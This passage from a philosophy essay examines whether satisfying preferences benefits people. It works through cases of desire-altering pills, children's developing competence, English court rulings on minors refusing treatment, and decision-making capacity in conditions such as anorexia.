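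The philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed a different solution. On his view, a frustrated desire is bad for a person, but satisfying it does her no good beyond avoiding that harm. Each morning's injection then counts as 0 instead of +10, so the drug brings no benefit. A serious drawback of this view is that a person whose every wish came true would score 0, the same as if she had never lived, and a person with one small disappointment would score less.

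Brian Barry suggested a more moderate view, that it is good for people to have their actual wants satisfied but not good for them to acquire wants just so that these can be satisfied. This fits most people's reaction to the drug. It also allows that once someone is addicted, it is better for her to get her injection than not. But as a general rule it excludes too much. Someone who teaches a lonely neighbour chess seems to have benefited her if she comes to love it, and her new wish to play is a large part of the benefit. Nearly everything a baby will ever want is something she doesn't want yet, and it would be absurd to conclude that a long and happy life would do her little good.

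The chess player enjoys her games, while Parfit's addict gets nothing from her injections except the end of an urge. This suggests that enjoyment explains the difference better than how long each has had her wish. Heathwood's requirement of genuine attraction separates the two cases in much the same way. On either account, the addict's 146,000 disappears. The billionaire's pill is harder to dismiss because it would make people truly enthusiastic about their new lives.

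### Replacing one's own desires

Dale Dorsey raises this harder problem with the case of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or take a pill that will permanently make her want to be a pilot on Earth, which she already is. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) simplifies the case by assuming that she would pass the tests and that the new desire would be exactly as strong as the old one. Faith then gets what she wants whichever option she takes, so a desire theory seems to imply that neither is better for her.

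Dorsey avoids this result by separating how well off a person is from what she has reason to do for her own sake. He argues that her self-interested reasons come only from what she already wants. Faith wants to be an astronaut, so she has a self-interested reason to take the tests. She does not yet want to remain a pilot, so she has no self-interested reason to take the pill, even if it would leave her just as well off.

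Yu objects that people sometimes do have reason to change what they want. One of his examples is a man who strongly wants to be taller. He can't grow, so he will be frustrated for as long as the desire lasts, and he would be much better off if he were content with his height. On Dorsey's view, he has no self-interested reason to become content. Another example is someone who longs to be a violinist but has no musical talent and a gift for engineering. It is hard to believe that her interests give her no reason to try to want a career in engineering instead.

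Yu's own solution is that Faith has other desires that the description of the case leaves out. People generally want to keep the ambitions that make them who they are. They don't want a drug to rearrange their minds, and they want their lives to have some meaning. Suppose Faith's wish to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her wish to keep that ambition a strength of 3. The pill would satisfy a new desire of strength 5 but frustrate the wish to keep her ambition. Yu also considers a pill that would give her a "counter-desire" of strength 3 to be rid of her ambition, and argues that she would still do better to refuse it.

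His reply depends on counting a desire that the pill may well remove. If it takes away her wish to keep her ambition along with the ambition itself, then on the concurrence condition there is nothing left to frustrate:

| | Yu's count | Counting only desires she has at the time |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes an astronaut | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| She takes the pill | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 |
| She takes the pill with the counter-desire | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

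Under concurrence, a pill that creates an equally strong counter-desire is enough to produce a tie. Yu's method produces a tie if the counter-desire is twice as strong, and he accepts that Faith's interests would then give her no reason to prefer either option. Self-respect might still give her a reason to stand by her ambition.

Yu makes this easier to accept by imagining a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily come to want vanilla. If she has no further wishes about the flavor, she is equally well off wanting and getting either one. He thinks Faith's case looks different only because we find it so hard to imagine her without further wishes.

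Faith's ambition doesn't deserve more weight just because she has had it for so long. The short man may have wanted to be taller since he was twelve, and that only makes his situation worse. Dorsey discusses a case adapted from Richard Arneson, in which an athlete who would only partly achieve his Olympic ambitions could take a pill and want nothing more than to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks this would be a terrible tragedy. Suppose instead that a man who has cared about nothing but shuffleboard for thirty years takes a pill that gives him a passion for athletics and some success at it. His old desire was just as entrenched, but few people would call his change a tragedy. The difference seems to depend on what the athlete would be giving up, not how long he has wanted it. That is hard to explain on any theory on which wanting something is all that makes it good.

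How entrenched a preference is can still matter indirectly. Faith has probably formed friendships and trained for years because of her ambition, and many of her other wishes would make little sense without it. Nothing else depends on a craving for ice cream, so losing it does no harm.

### Binding a later self

People who expect their preferences to change sometimes try to limit what they can do later. Homer's Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast, where he could listen without acting on that wish. People with recurring mental illness do something similar when they leave instructions to be given treatment that they expect to refuse later.

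The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a voluntary contract of this kind with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers who signed it put money into a savings account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it. But smokers randomly chosen to get the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 3 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 27 percentage points.

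The trial shows that some people will risk their own money to make one of their preferences win over another, but not that the preference they backed was the right one. We think it was, but mainly because we already know that smoking is bad for people. An anorexic patient could sign a contract to forfeit money whenever she gained weight, but starving would still be bad for her. We also can't infer much from the 89% who declined, since some may have been happy to smoke and others may have expected to fail.

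Nobody can plan ahead for every sudden wish, and a hospital may have to decide at night whether to act on one. *Decisional Capacity After Dark* (Appel, 2023) describes a hypothetical Mrs. A, a 55-year-old widow who arrives with severe chest pain. When she mentions that somebody needs to feed her cat, a nursing aide tells her that she has more important things to think about. Mrs. A is furious and refuses all tests and demands to leave, knowing that she could die. She says she will take care of the cat and then go to a hospital that is kinder to cat owners.

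Mrs. A would probably pass the usual American test of decision-making capacity. The test requires a consistent choice, but Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, who developed it, suggest that doctors can check for consistency by repeating the question a few minutes later. Appel argues that this may capture what a patient wants at one moment but miss what she has wanted for years and will want again by the next morning. Mrs. A might well agree to the tests after an hour and an apology. Like the people who switched from apples to chocolate, she doesn't lack information.

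Appel's proposal doesn't depend on treating the calm Mrs. A as the real one, which one could dispute because anger sometimes brings out what people care about most. When the risk is high and the reason for leaving seems slight, he would have doctors find out more about her values and see whether her wish lasts, perhaps overnight. If a neighbour confirms that she has always said she would die for that cat, he thinks they should let her go at once. He would also have doctors accept a refusal at once from a Christian Scientist who declines medicine on religious grounds, or a patient with terminal cancer who declines an emergency operation, because a few more hours are unlikely to change their minds.

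Waiting also avoids one kind of irreversible mistake. If Mrs. A stays until morning, she can still leave then, but if she goes home and has a fatal heart attack, she can't change her mind. However, keeping her may frighten or humiliate her, and put her and her neighbours off going to hospital in future. And if she means what she says about seeking treatment elsewhere, keeping her overnight to see whether her wish lasts could use up the hours in which another hospital might have saved her life.

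## Children: wishes formed before the capacity to judge

A two-year-old who screams and pulls her arm away from a vaccination needle will not be able to judge vaccines for many years, so keeping her until morning and asking again, as doctors can with Mrs. A, won't help. Telling the child the facts won't help either. To see why a moment's pain is worth bearing, she would have to understand what measles is, how likely she is to catch it, and that next year will be as real as today. By the time she understood all this, she would no longer be a toddler, and most of what she wants would have changed. The car buyer, by contrast, needed to hear only one number, and her tastes would have stayed the same afterwards.

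### Whose informed preferences?

The informed-preference view implies that the vaccination is in her interests if she would want it with better information. One way to apply this is to leave her tastes alone and add only knowledge. She wants, for its own sake, not to be hurt, to be held and to play. An adviser who cared only about these things, but knew about measles, could still recommend the needle. Suppose the injection frustrates wants with a total strength of 5, measles would frustrate wants worth 2,000, and she has a one in a hundred chance of catching it this year if nobody vaccinates her:

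2,000 × 1/100 = 20, which is more than 5

An adviser who shared a child's tastes would give poor advice about school. A five-year-old who hates learning to read has no wishes about what she will do at thirty, so the adviser would have little reason to make her continue.

Asking the adult a child will become reveals only some of what is good for the child. A woman of thirty is usually glad that somebody taught her to read, but she may care nothing about the toy rabbit she lost when she was three, even though finding it would have been very good for her at the time. A four-year-old dying of cancer still benefits from stories and pain relief, though there will be no future adult to ask about them.

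Another difficulty is that parents help to produce the adult whose opinion we want, as Baines (2015) points out in *Making Medical Decisions for Children*. He imagines a boy whose religious parents have him circumcised, and who grows up to be an active member of their community and glad of their choice. If less devout parents had raised the same boy and left him uncircumcised, he might have been just as glad of that. His later approval therefore can't show which upbringing was better for him. The billionaire's pill raised the same problem, but the person who took it at least had earlier adult preferences to compare with the new ones.

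The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that her parents should leave as many choices as possible for her to make when she grows up. Baines thinks this is good advice about decisions that can wait, but many can't. A promising young gymnast must choose between training for long hours and keeping up with his schoolwork, and may fall short in both if he tries to do both. Parents of a profoundly deaf baby face a harder choice. Cochlear implants work best before the age of two, and children sign better the earlier they start. Baines argues that parents who try to keep both options open may leave the child with poor speech and poor signing.

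Railton's ideal adviser seems better suited to children, since he could consider both the rabbit and the reading. But he needs some wants of his own before the facts can affect his advice. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, gave his adviser an adult's aims and tastes. If the toddler's adviser has only her wants, he will neglect her schooling. If he also cares how her whole life goes, he will give sensible advice, but only because we added that concern ourselves. His advice then depends on some idea of what is good for a child, which the theory was supposed to explain.

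The actual-preference view avoids this problem because it doesn't need to improve anybody's wishes. A life with reading in it will probably satisfy more of the wants that the child will actually have. Baines objects that the view gives the wrong result for children of smokers, who are more likely to become smokers themselves. He argues that, on a desire theory, such a child isn't harmed as long as she gets her cigarettes. Heathwood's answer is that lung disease would frustrate many of her other desires. The actual-preference view has more trouble with an upbringing that leaves a child healthy but with few ambitions, all of them easily satisfied.

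### Lin's argument from newborns

Newborn babies have even fewer attitudes than toddlers, but their lives can clearly go well or badly. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin uses this fact against a large family of theories he calls sophisticated, which make a person's good depend on fairly advanced mental abilities. One such theory holds that something is good for you if and only if, and because, you value it, where valuing a thing involves believing that it is good. Lin counts Connie Rosati, Dale Dorsey and Wayne Sumner among those who have proposed sophisticated theories. Hedonism is simple in his sense because it requires only a capacity for pleasure. The view that welfare consists in satisfied desires is also simple.

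No sophisticated theory can be true of newborns, since it would imply that none of them is ever doing well. Its defenders can reply that they meant it to apply only to people with the necessary abilities. Lin's answer is to follow one baby as he grows up. Suppose that hedonism is true of Baby for now, and that each of his days contains 20 units of pleasure and 2 of pain. One day he becomes able to value things, so the sophisticated theory starts to apply to him, but for a while he doesn't happen to value anything. His pleasures and pains stay the same:

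the day before: 20 − 2 = 18

the day after: 0, because he values nothing yet

Lin finds it unbelievable that Baby's welfare could collapse merely because he has gained an ability. Lin concludes that sophisticated theories are probably false of adults too.

Switching to the new theory only when Baby first values something, as a defender might suggest, just delays the collapse in his welfare. Suppose the first thing he values, with a strength of 1, is that his tower of blocks stay up, and his sister knocks it down. His welfare falls from 18 to −1, though he is enjoying his day almost as much as before.

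One reply is that simple desires are enough for welfare. Newborns seem to want milk and warmth, even if they can't yet rank one above the other. A theory stated in terms of comparative preferences may therefore leave newborns out, while one stated in terms of desires can include them. But a baby may also enjoy a warm bath without having wanted it beforehand or, perhaps, wanting anything during it. If the bath is still good for him, welfare can't depend on desire alone. Pallies avoids this difficulty by relying on what a baby is disposed to take pleasure in. Lin (2017), in *Against Welfare Subjectivism*, rejects nearly every other form of subjectivism because of newborns.

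Another reply is that children's welfare differs in kind from adults'. *In defence of welfare subjectivism* proposes that a person's welfare depends on her judgements about what is good or bad for her or, if she can't make such judgements, on her desires. This view allows newborns to have welfare, but a version of Baby's story can be used as an objection to it. On the day he becomes able to judge, his desire for milk stops counting, so his welfare falls for no good reason. If he gains the ability over several months instead, his welfare falls gradually, but still for no good reason.

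The most convincing reply is that welfare has more than one source. Pleasure is good for Baby throughout his life, and as he gains new abilities, other things become good or bad for him too, such as friendships and the success or failure of projects he values. In *Subjectivists Should Say*, Hawkins suggests something similar about pain, that an unpleasant sensation is bad for someone because of how it feels, unless that person likes or values it. A newborn's colic is bad for him although he has no opinion about it, while a runner may welcome her aching legs. Hawkins notes that this view is neither purely subjective nor purely objective. Accepting that welfare has several sources concedes most of Lin's argument, because it means that part of an adult's welfare is as simple as a baby's.

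### An objective account for young children

Baines goes further and argues that young children's interests are wholly objective. A baby has no attitude to most of the things that matter to her, such as her future education. If interests always depended on attitudes, he argues, we would have to use her parents' attitudes instead. We could point out mistakes in their reasoning, but if they stuck to their decision we would have no grounds for overriding it. Yet parents can be wrong about their child's interests. He gives the example of Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their infant because their faith forbids it.

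A subjectivist can answer this argument without treating the parents' wishes as a substitute for the child's. He can say that the parents are wrong about what she wants or will want, and that if she dies for lack of blood she will lose everything she would have wanted and got. Baines also says that a child's desires are an unreliable guide to her welfare because adults may overrule them, but whether adults have that authority is a separate question from what is good for her.

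He is more persuasive about what children need. He sorts their interests into three overlapping groups. Biomedical interests concern healthy functioning and growth. Experiential interests concern how life feels, which for a baby means being warm, fed and comfortable. Developmental interests concern the abilities a child acquires. These interests are much the same for all babies at first, and become more individual as one child takes to mathematics and another to football. This is why we can be confident that vaccination is good for a baby and cigarette smoke is bad for her, even though we know nothing about her personality. Whatever she comes to want, she will almost certainly need a working body and a properly developed mind.

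Someone who thinks health is good only because it helps people get what they want could also accept that last point. The dying four-year-old is a better test because her comfort matters now, whatever it leads to, and it is natural to explain this by how she feels. The list helps less where the groups conflict or where normal development could take different forms. Baines does not say which upbringing is best for the deaf baby. In general, he wants parents and doctors to give reasons and try to reach a reasonable agreement, with neither having final authority to decide the child's interests.

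Baines thinks that because children become adults gradually, an objective account should apply to adults too, unless someone can explain why not. But new kinds of interest can appear during gradual growth. Baines himself says that older children have interests that depend on their particular talents and enthusiasms. As these develop, a child's preferences become better evidence of what would benefit her.

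### When competence develops

In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, Weithorn and Campbell (1982) tested how well 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 could make medical decisions. The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds were worse at understanding the information and reasoning about it, but the treatments they preferred were about as reasonable as those the older groups preferred. So a child's preference can be fairly good evidence of her interests before she can explain or defend it, at least when the options are ordinary.

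Hein, Troost and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, studied 161 patients aged 6 to 18 at Dutch hospitals. All of them were eligible for real medical studies, so they had an actual decision to make. The researchers interviewed them to assess whether they could understand the information, apply it to themselves, reason about it and express a choice. Competence was unlikely below the age of 9.6 and probable above 11.2. The best single dividing line was 10.4 years, which correctly identified 81% of the competent children and 84% of the others. The interviews classed 61 children as incompetent, so these percentages correspond to roughly the following numbers:

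| | Older than the dividing line | Younger than the dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| Competent (100) | 81 | 19 |
| Not competent (61) | 10 | 51 |

Even the best age limit would therefore have misclassified about 29 of the 161 children, or 18%. A smaller study, *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children’s Competence to Consent*, found a similar pattern among 17 children deciding about genetic tests for heart disease. Those judged competent averaged 12.1 years old, and the others averaged 9.3.

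Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015) analysed the 161 patients further in *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* and found that age explained about 56% of the variation in competence and intelligence about 13%. Experience of illness made no clear difference, which surprised them, since a child who has spent years in hospital might seem to know more about what she is choosing. Parents were more generous than the assessors and thought that 125 of 159 children could decide for themselves, including 33 of the 60 whom the assessors had judged incompetent.

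These results don't show that a twelve-year-old's preferences reliably match her interests. In a policy paper, *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) from the same group admit that the interviews might miss "immature values". A child may reason well from goals that she will soon give up. Deciding whether to join a study is also fairly calm, with time to think and consult parents, whereas a decision about treatment may be urgent and frightening. The researchers recommend asking both the child and her parents for consent once the child is twelve.

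Teenagers do less well at some other decisions. Grisso (2003) compared 927 adolescents with 466 young adults on the abilities a defendant needs to stand trial. Those aged 15 and under did worse, and adolescents more often complied with authority, for example when deciding about plea agreements. According to the MacArthur Foundation, 16- and 17-year-olds did as well as adults on the basic abilities. According to UC Irvine, the psychologist Elizabeth Cauffman found that logical reasoning reaches adult levels long before people have the emotional maturity to control impulses. She thinks adolescents can weigh medical options because they seldom have to choose quickly and can often consult adults.

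### When a young person's stated wish is a true one

English law's best-known rule on children's wishes comes from *Gillick*, a 1980s case about whether doctors could give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The law presumes that a child under 16 can't make her own medical decisions, but she can rebut this by showing "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to grasp fully what her doctors propose. Lawyers call such a child Gillick competent. At 16 the presumption reverses. The Family Law Reform Act 1969 makes the consent of a 16- or 17-year-old as effective as an adult's, and courts assess her capacity by the adult test.

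In two cases in the early 1990s, however, the Court of Appeal held that judges could override a young person's refusal of treatment. R, a fifteen-year-old, didn't want antipsychotic drugs because of their side effects. W, a sixteen-year-old with anorexia, wanted to stay at the clinic already treating her rather than move to one that would force-feed her. In *True Wishes*, Dickenson and Jones (1995) criticise these decisions and consider three possible justifications for treating a young person's stated wish as something other than her true wish.

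R might have been less rational than an adult, because children have had less practice at judging probabilities. But Dickenson and Jones cite a finding that only about half of adults reach the most advanced stage of abstract reasoning, while some children under twelve already show parts of it. R had considered the drugs' side effects and weighed the risks differently from her doctor, as adults often do without losing the right to refuse treatment.

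A child's identity might be less settled, so that her wish expresses a passing phase. Dickenson and Jones take this possibility seriously, particularly when she is under stress, and suggest comparing her wish with what she has said before. But they also argue that people form their identities partly by making decisions and living with the results. If adults never let her choose, her values will stay unsettled for longer.

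Finally, she might be less autonomous. Dickenson and Jones reply that respect for autonomy is a moral requirement about how to treat people, not a reward for reasoning well, and that it applies to the young too. They conclude that courts should assess each young person's abilities individually instead of drawing a line at eighteen.

Only the points about rationality and identity help to show whether her wish matches her interests. If she reasons well from values she has held for years, her preference is better evidence of what is good for her. Her right to decide doesn't strengthen that evidence. A wish can be truly hers and still be bad for her, so the term "true wish" is misleading if it suggests otherwise. Courts make the opposite mistake if they decide what would be best for her and then conclude that she can't truly want anything else. Hein and colleagues cite research showing a similar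 problem among doctors, who tend to judge a child competent when her decision agrees with their own view of her interests.

Courts can also set a very high standard for capacity. *Transformative Choice and Decision-Making Capacity* (Black, Forsberg and Skelton, 2023) examines three cases from the 1990s in which Jehovah's Witnesses under 16 refused blood. One judge was impressed by the intelligence of a boy called E and accepted that he knew he might die. The judge still found that E lacked capacity, because he did not grasp the pain and fear he would suffer or how distressing it would be to watch his family grieve. In another case, the court counted it against a girl called L that she did not know how horrible her death would be, even though nobody had told her.

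Black and colleagues argue that these courts expected the patients to understand what dying would feel like, which the leading cases don't require of adults. This requirement resembles Sidgwick's perfect forecast, except that patients must meet it before they may refuse treatment. They think there is good reason to want adults to have this knowledge too, because how an option would feel matters to whether it is worth choosing. But they suggest that the value of letting adults run their own lives may justify not requiring it. If so, the law's lower standard for adults is not evidence that adults have made a better forecast.

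The law on refusals has not changed since Dickenson and Jones wrote. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old of treatment determinative?* describes a 2021 case in which a judge upheld it against a wide-ranging challenge. In May 2026 the High Court considered the case of GH, a 15-year-old with leukaemia who had at times resisted further treatment. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), a psychiatrist did not find that she clearly lacked Gillick competence. When new tests then confirmed that the disease had returned, she changed her mind and agreed to treatment, as an adult might have. Harcourt Chambers' *Martha Gray in University College London Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v GH* reports that the court still declared the treatment to be in her best interests, partly because it had to continue without interruption.

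Two other Jehovah's Witnesses, E and F, whose cases reached the Court of Appeal in 2021, had the information they needed to decide. E (a girl, not the boy in the earlier case) had appendicitis and agreed to surgery but not to blood. Patel, Gardner and Kelly (2022), in *The Inherent Jurisdiction and Serious Medical Treatment*, put the risk of a haemorrhage requiring blood at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) explains that judges accepted that both patients were competent, but declared that doctors could lawfully give them blood to prevent death or serious injury. Neither needed a transfusion in the end. Granet (2021), in *Jehovah’s Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*, gives F's age as 17 years and 5 months. Seven months later, at 18, F's refusal would have been decisive, though a transfusion would have done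 F just as much good or harm.

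## Mental illness: wishes formed without the capacity to decide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that the law in many Western countries presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions. An adult who refuses a life-saving operation therefore doesn't have to convince anyone that she is right, and someone else decides for her only if she lacks the capacity to decide. A man with psychosis who has refused treatment for months may lack that capacity, but his doctors can't infer this from his refusal, since people with no mental illness refuse treatment too.

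### The four abilities

The most widely used test is Appelbaum and Grisso's, which Mrs. A, the widow worried about her cat, would probably have passed. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* traces it to American court rulings of the 1980s, from which clinicians took the abilities that judges had treated as relevant. A patient needs four:

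1. expressing a choice: she can reach a decision and communicate it;
2. understanding: she can grasp the relevant facts and put them in her own words;
3. appreciation: she believes that these facts are true of her;
4. reasoning: she can consider several outcomes and see what each would mean for the things she cares about.

Appreciation is easy to confuse with understanding. In *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, Hawkins (2023) describes a patient in intensive care who follows everything his doctors say about how ill he is, but believes that he is fine and that they are not really doctors. He understands the facts without appreciating them. Disbelief counts against a patient only when it comes from something like a delusion, so someone who rejects the medical facts on religious grounds can still meet the standard for appreciation. The standard for reasoning is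 low, and Hawkins remarks that many philosophers would hardly recognise it as a reasoning requirement.

All four abilities concern how a patient decides, not what she chooses. If even death can sometimes be a rational choice, doctors can't conclude that a patient lacks capacity just because she chooses it. *Capacity, value neutrality and the ability to consider the future* (Craigie, 2013) quotes a warning in an English judgment that a patient's view may reflect "a difference in values rather than an absence of competence". In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a similar test, which is whether the person can understand, retain, and use or weigh the relevant information, and communicate a decision.

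A person's choice can therefore be good or bad for them whether or not they pass the test for capacity. A man who refuses a drug because he thinks his doctors are impostors is still better off without it if he is allergic to it.

### What a diagnosis shows

To find a patient incapable, doctors who use the four abilities must show that mental illness is interfering with the specific decision being made. The same patient may be unable to decide about surgery but able to decide about a blood test. People once assumed that anyone with a mental illness was incapable of making any decision.

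*A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) summarised eleven earlier reviews. One found that the median share of psychiatric inpatients who lacked capacity was 29%. Another found that 45% of patients in psychiatric settings lacked it, compared with 34% in ordinary medical settings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

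*Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 later studies and also concluded that most psychiatric inpatients can make decisions about treatment. But the studies' results varied widely, partly because Appelbaum and Grisso's interview has no official pass mark. In one sample of 215 inpatients, researchers found only 4 people (1.86%) wholly unable to consent when they used a very low cut-off, but 75 (34.9%) lacking capacity when they applied Irish legal criteria.

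The measured rate of incapacity also depends on whom doctors choose to assess. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of hospital records, found a much higher rate, with 63.6% of assessed admissions lacking capacity. However, doctors had recorded an assessment for only 14% of admissions with schizophrenia, and they presumably picked mainly the patients whose capacity they doubted.

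Many patients regain capacity. In another study that Marcó-García and colleagues reviewed, the proportion of patients without capacity fell from 24.3% at admission to 5.4% at follow-up. They also describe two studies of electroconvulsive therapy in which more than half the patients lacked the capacity to decide about the treatment. Symptoms generally improved afterwards, both in these patients and in those who had capacity. The treatment may therefore be equally good for both groups.

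### Terence and Donna

Hawkins thinks some patients have all four abilities and still aren't in a position to decide. One example is Terence, a young man diagnosed with anorexia two years ago. He has relapsed and will probably die unless he accepts medical feeding. He says he knows he is ill and may die, but he would rather die than gain weight. He passes the test for the four abilities, so his doctors respect his refusal, and he dies a few weeks later.

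Donna is an artist in her fifties with diabetes and many close friends. She became depressed after surgeons amputated one of her legs, but she responded well to treatment and came to enjoy life again. When she needs a second amputation, she takes the news calmly. Then her husband visits her in hospital and tells her he is leaving her for someone else. She refuses everything except comfort care, including the routine antibiotics that would prevent an infection. A psychiatrist finds that she has capacity, and she dies of an infection within days.

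Both cases are invented, but Donna's is based on a real patient whom the psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern described. Halpern argues that extreme emotion can give people false beliefs about their future that no evidence will shift while the emotion lasts. Donna can recite her prognosis accurately, but she can't believe she will ever be happy again, and this changes what she wants.

Heathwood can easily explain why refusing treatment is bad for Donna, since she would otherwise have gone on to want and get many things. The informed-preference view has more difficulty, especially with Terence. He already knows the medical facts, and an ideal adviser who knew far more but still ranked thinness above life would endorse his preference. The view gives a different answer only if knowing what recovery feels like would change that ranking. Donna does hold a false belief, but telling her the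 truth, the usual remedy, doesn't work.

Hawkins based Terence on a 2006 study by Jacinta Tan and colleagues, who interviewed ten female patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and gave them Appelbaum and Grisso's competence test. All ten counted as competent, although Hawkins notes that two clearly lacked appreciation. *Appreciating Anorexia* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 2006) reports that the patients generally understood their illness and reasoned normally about treatment, but some said they would rather die than face the alternatives, such as losing their identity or feeling disgusting. Tan and colleagues concluded that anorexia can impair a patient's ability to refuse treatment in ways that the test misses.

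Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, found this surprising because the test had erred in the other direction for dementia, depression and schizophrenia, identifying more patients as impaired than doctors did using their own judgement.

Ten patients are too few to show how common Terence's condition is, and some were young enough for their values to be changing anyway. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* describes a larger study of 70 women, with an average age of 27. The test rated 43 of them as having full capacity and 25 as having diminished capacity, while clinical judgement rated 46 and 24. So the test does identify problems in many patients with anorexia. But the similar totals don't show whether both methods picked out the same women, or whether either was right about someone like Terence.

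*Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013) found in later interviews that anxiety could dominate what patients believed, so that their real grounds for a decision differed from the reasons they gave. Inner conflict also made their preferences unstable. This matters for the evidential view, because a preference is poor evidence of what would benefit a patient if it keeps changing and she misexplains it. *The ability to value* notes that many patients want intensely to be thin but also don't want to die. Doctors can question such a patient's refusal by appealing to her wish to live, without telling her that thinness is the wrong thing to want. But this is little help with Terence, who says plainly which of the two matters more to him.

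### Capacity as keeping track of one's interests

Hawkins argues that we care whether patients reason well because someone who can't put facts together is unlikely to achieve her aim, which in medicine is normally her own welfare. But most adults want to make their own decisions, including bad ones, so a test that only very prudent people could pass would be unacceptable. The people who need protection are those who are worse than most at looking after themselves. Hawkins therefore defines decision-making capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can.

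Patients sometimes put other things ahead of their own interests. A father might decline expensive care, for example, to leave more money to his children. Hawkins thinks he should be free to do this, provided he is able to look after his own interests when he wants to. If he lacks that ability, she says, the freedom to sacrifice his interests isn't really meaningful.

Her definition is close to Hausman's condition that a person must be a competent judge of what is good for them. It also fits the earlier point that a wish is poor evidence of a person's interests if they would have had it whether or not it served those interests. Terence would refuse any treatment that made him gain weight, whether it would ruin his life or give him fifty happy years.

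In practice, Hawkins would keep the four abilities and add to them. A patient who has all four would still lack capacity for a particular decision if, and only if, both of the following are true:

1. there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own interests;
2. she has a condition known to make people more likely than usual to make such mistakes.

Hawkins thinks Terence meets both requirements because he still has a high chance of full recovery and would probably find the years ahead good by his own standards. She is less sure about patients who have had severe anorexia for many years, whose chances of full recovery are much lower and who often report a poor quality of life. She thinks it isn't clear enough that refusing treatment would be a mistake for them, though she doesn't claim that refusing would be good for them. On her proposal, they would keep the right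 to decide.

Donna's refusal looks like a mistake too, given her friends, her work and her earlier recovery. But the psychiatrists Hawkins consulted disagreed about whether Donna had a recognised disorder. Hawkins suggests a separate category for people who can't think or care about their likely future just after terrible news. If that category proved too vague, she would limit her proposal to people with clear diagnoses. Donna would then be free to refuse, even though refusing would be just as bad for her.

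### Whether this requires a theory of welfare

Doctors can't decide whether a patient is making a mistake about her interests without some idea of what those interests are. Hawkins tries to assume only three things that almost every theory of well-being accepts: happiness, meaning a generally positive emotional outlook, is good for a person; being able to engage with the people and projects that matter to her is also good; and suffering is bad. Doctors must judge all three from the patient's own point of view, and only a choice that is much worse for her than some easily available alternative counts as a serious mistake.

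This resembles Hausman's reliance on platitudes, and it has the same strengths and limits. For Donna, all three considerations favour taking the antibiotics. For Freud, who preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly, they conflicted, because painkillers would have reduced his suffering but also his ability to work. Hawkins's three considerations don't determine whether relief or work mattered more. Since it was far from clear that he was making a mistake, her proposal would leave the decision to him. So the proposal doesn't need a complete theory of welfare, but only because it doesn't resolve hard cases.

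How to judge a patient's choice is disputed. Hawkins says we should judge it by how the patient is likely to view it over time, as she lives with the consequences. If doctors treat Terence and he recovers, he will probably be glad. But recovery will have changed the values by which he judges the treatment, much as an upbringing shapes the adult who later approves of it. Terence can at least compare his recovered values with those he held for years before his illness, but someone who became ill at twelve might have very little to compare them with.

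Craigie discusses a more basic question, whether anyone has to care about her future at all. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought a person who gives her future no weight fails to see herself as someone who lasts through time. Parfit thought the link between a person now and the same person years later depends on how much of her memory, character and interests survives, so ignoring a very different later self need not be irrational. But even on Parfit's view, Donna has reason to care about the coming year, because once her shock passed she would probably be very like the woman who calmly agreed to surgery. Parfit's view is more of a problem in Terence's case if recovery would greatly change what Terence values.

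Craigie thinks we often need to look at a patient's wishes over time to see what has gone wrong. Someone in a manic episode may be acting rationally on what she wants that week. But Craigie also thinks this approach is hard to reconcile with the law's aim of staying neutral about people's values, because it means telling a patient that she ought to care about something she doesn't care about now.

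### Whether doctors would impose their own values

Hawkins accepts that her proposal breaks the rule of neutrality as people usually understand it. She argues that the rule has two purposes, preventing doctors from imposing their values and leaving people free to make mistakes, and that her proposal respects both. Specially trained psychiatrists would make the assessment with colleagues and would have to justify their views to one another. If they couldn't agree that the patient was making a serious mistake, she would decide for herself.

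Her second requirement also reduces the number of wrongful findings, for a reason she doesn't give. Suppose assessors correctly identify 80% of serious mistakes but also wrongly see a mistake in 5% of sensible choices. (The figures are invented.) How often they are right when they think they have found a mistake depends on how common such mistakes are:

| | Serious mistakes per 1,000 refusals | Correctly identified | Sensible choices wrongly called mistakes | Share of findings that are right |
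|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 20 | 16 | 49 | 16 ÷ 65 = 25% |
| Patients with a condition that makes mistakes common | 500 | 400 | 25 | 400 ÷ 425 = 94% |
| The same patients, with prejudiced assessors | 500 | 400 | 250 | 400 ÷ 650 = 62% |

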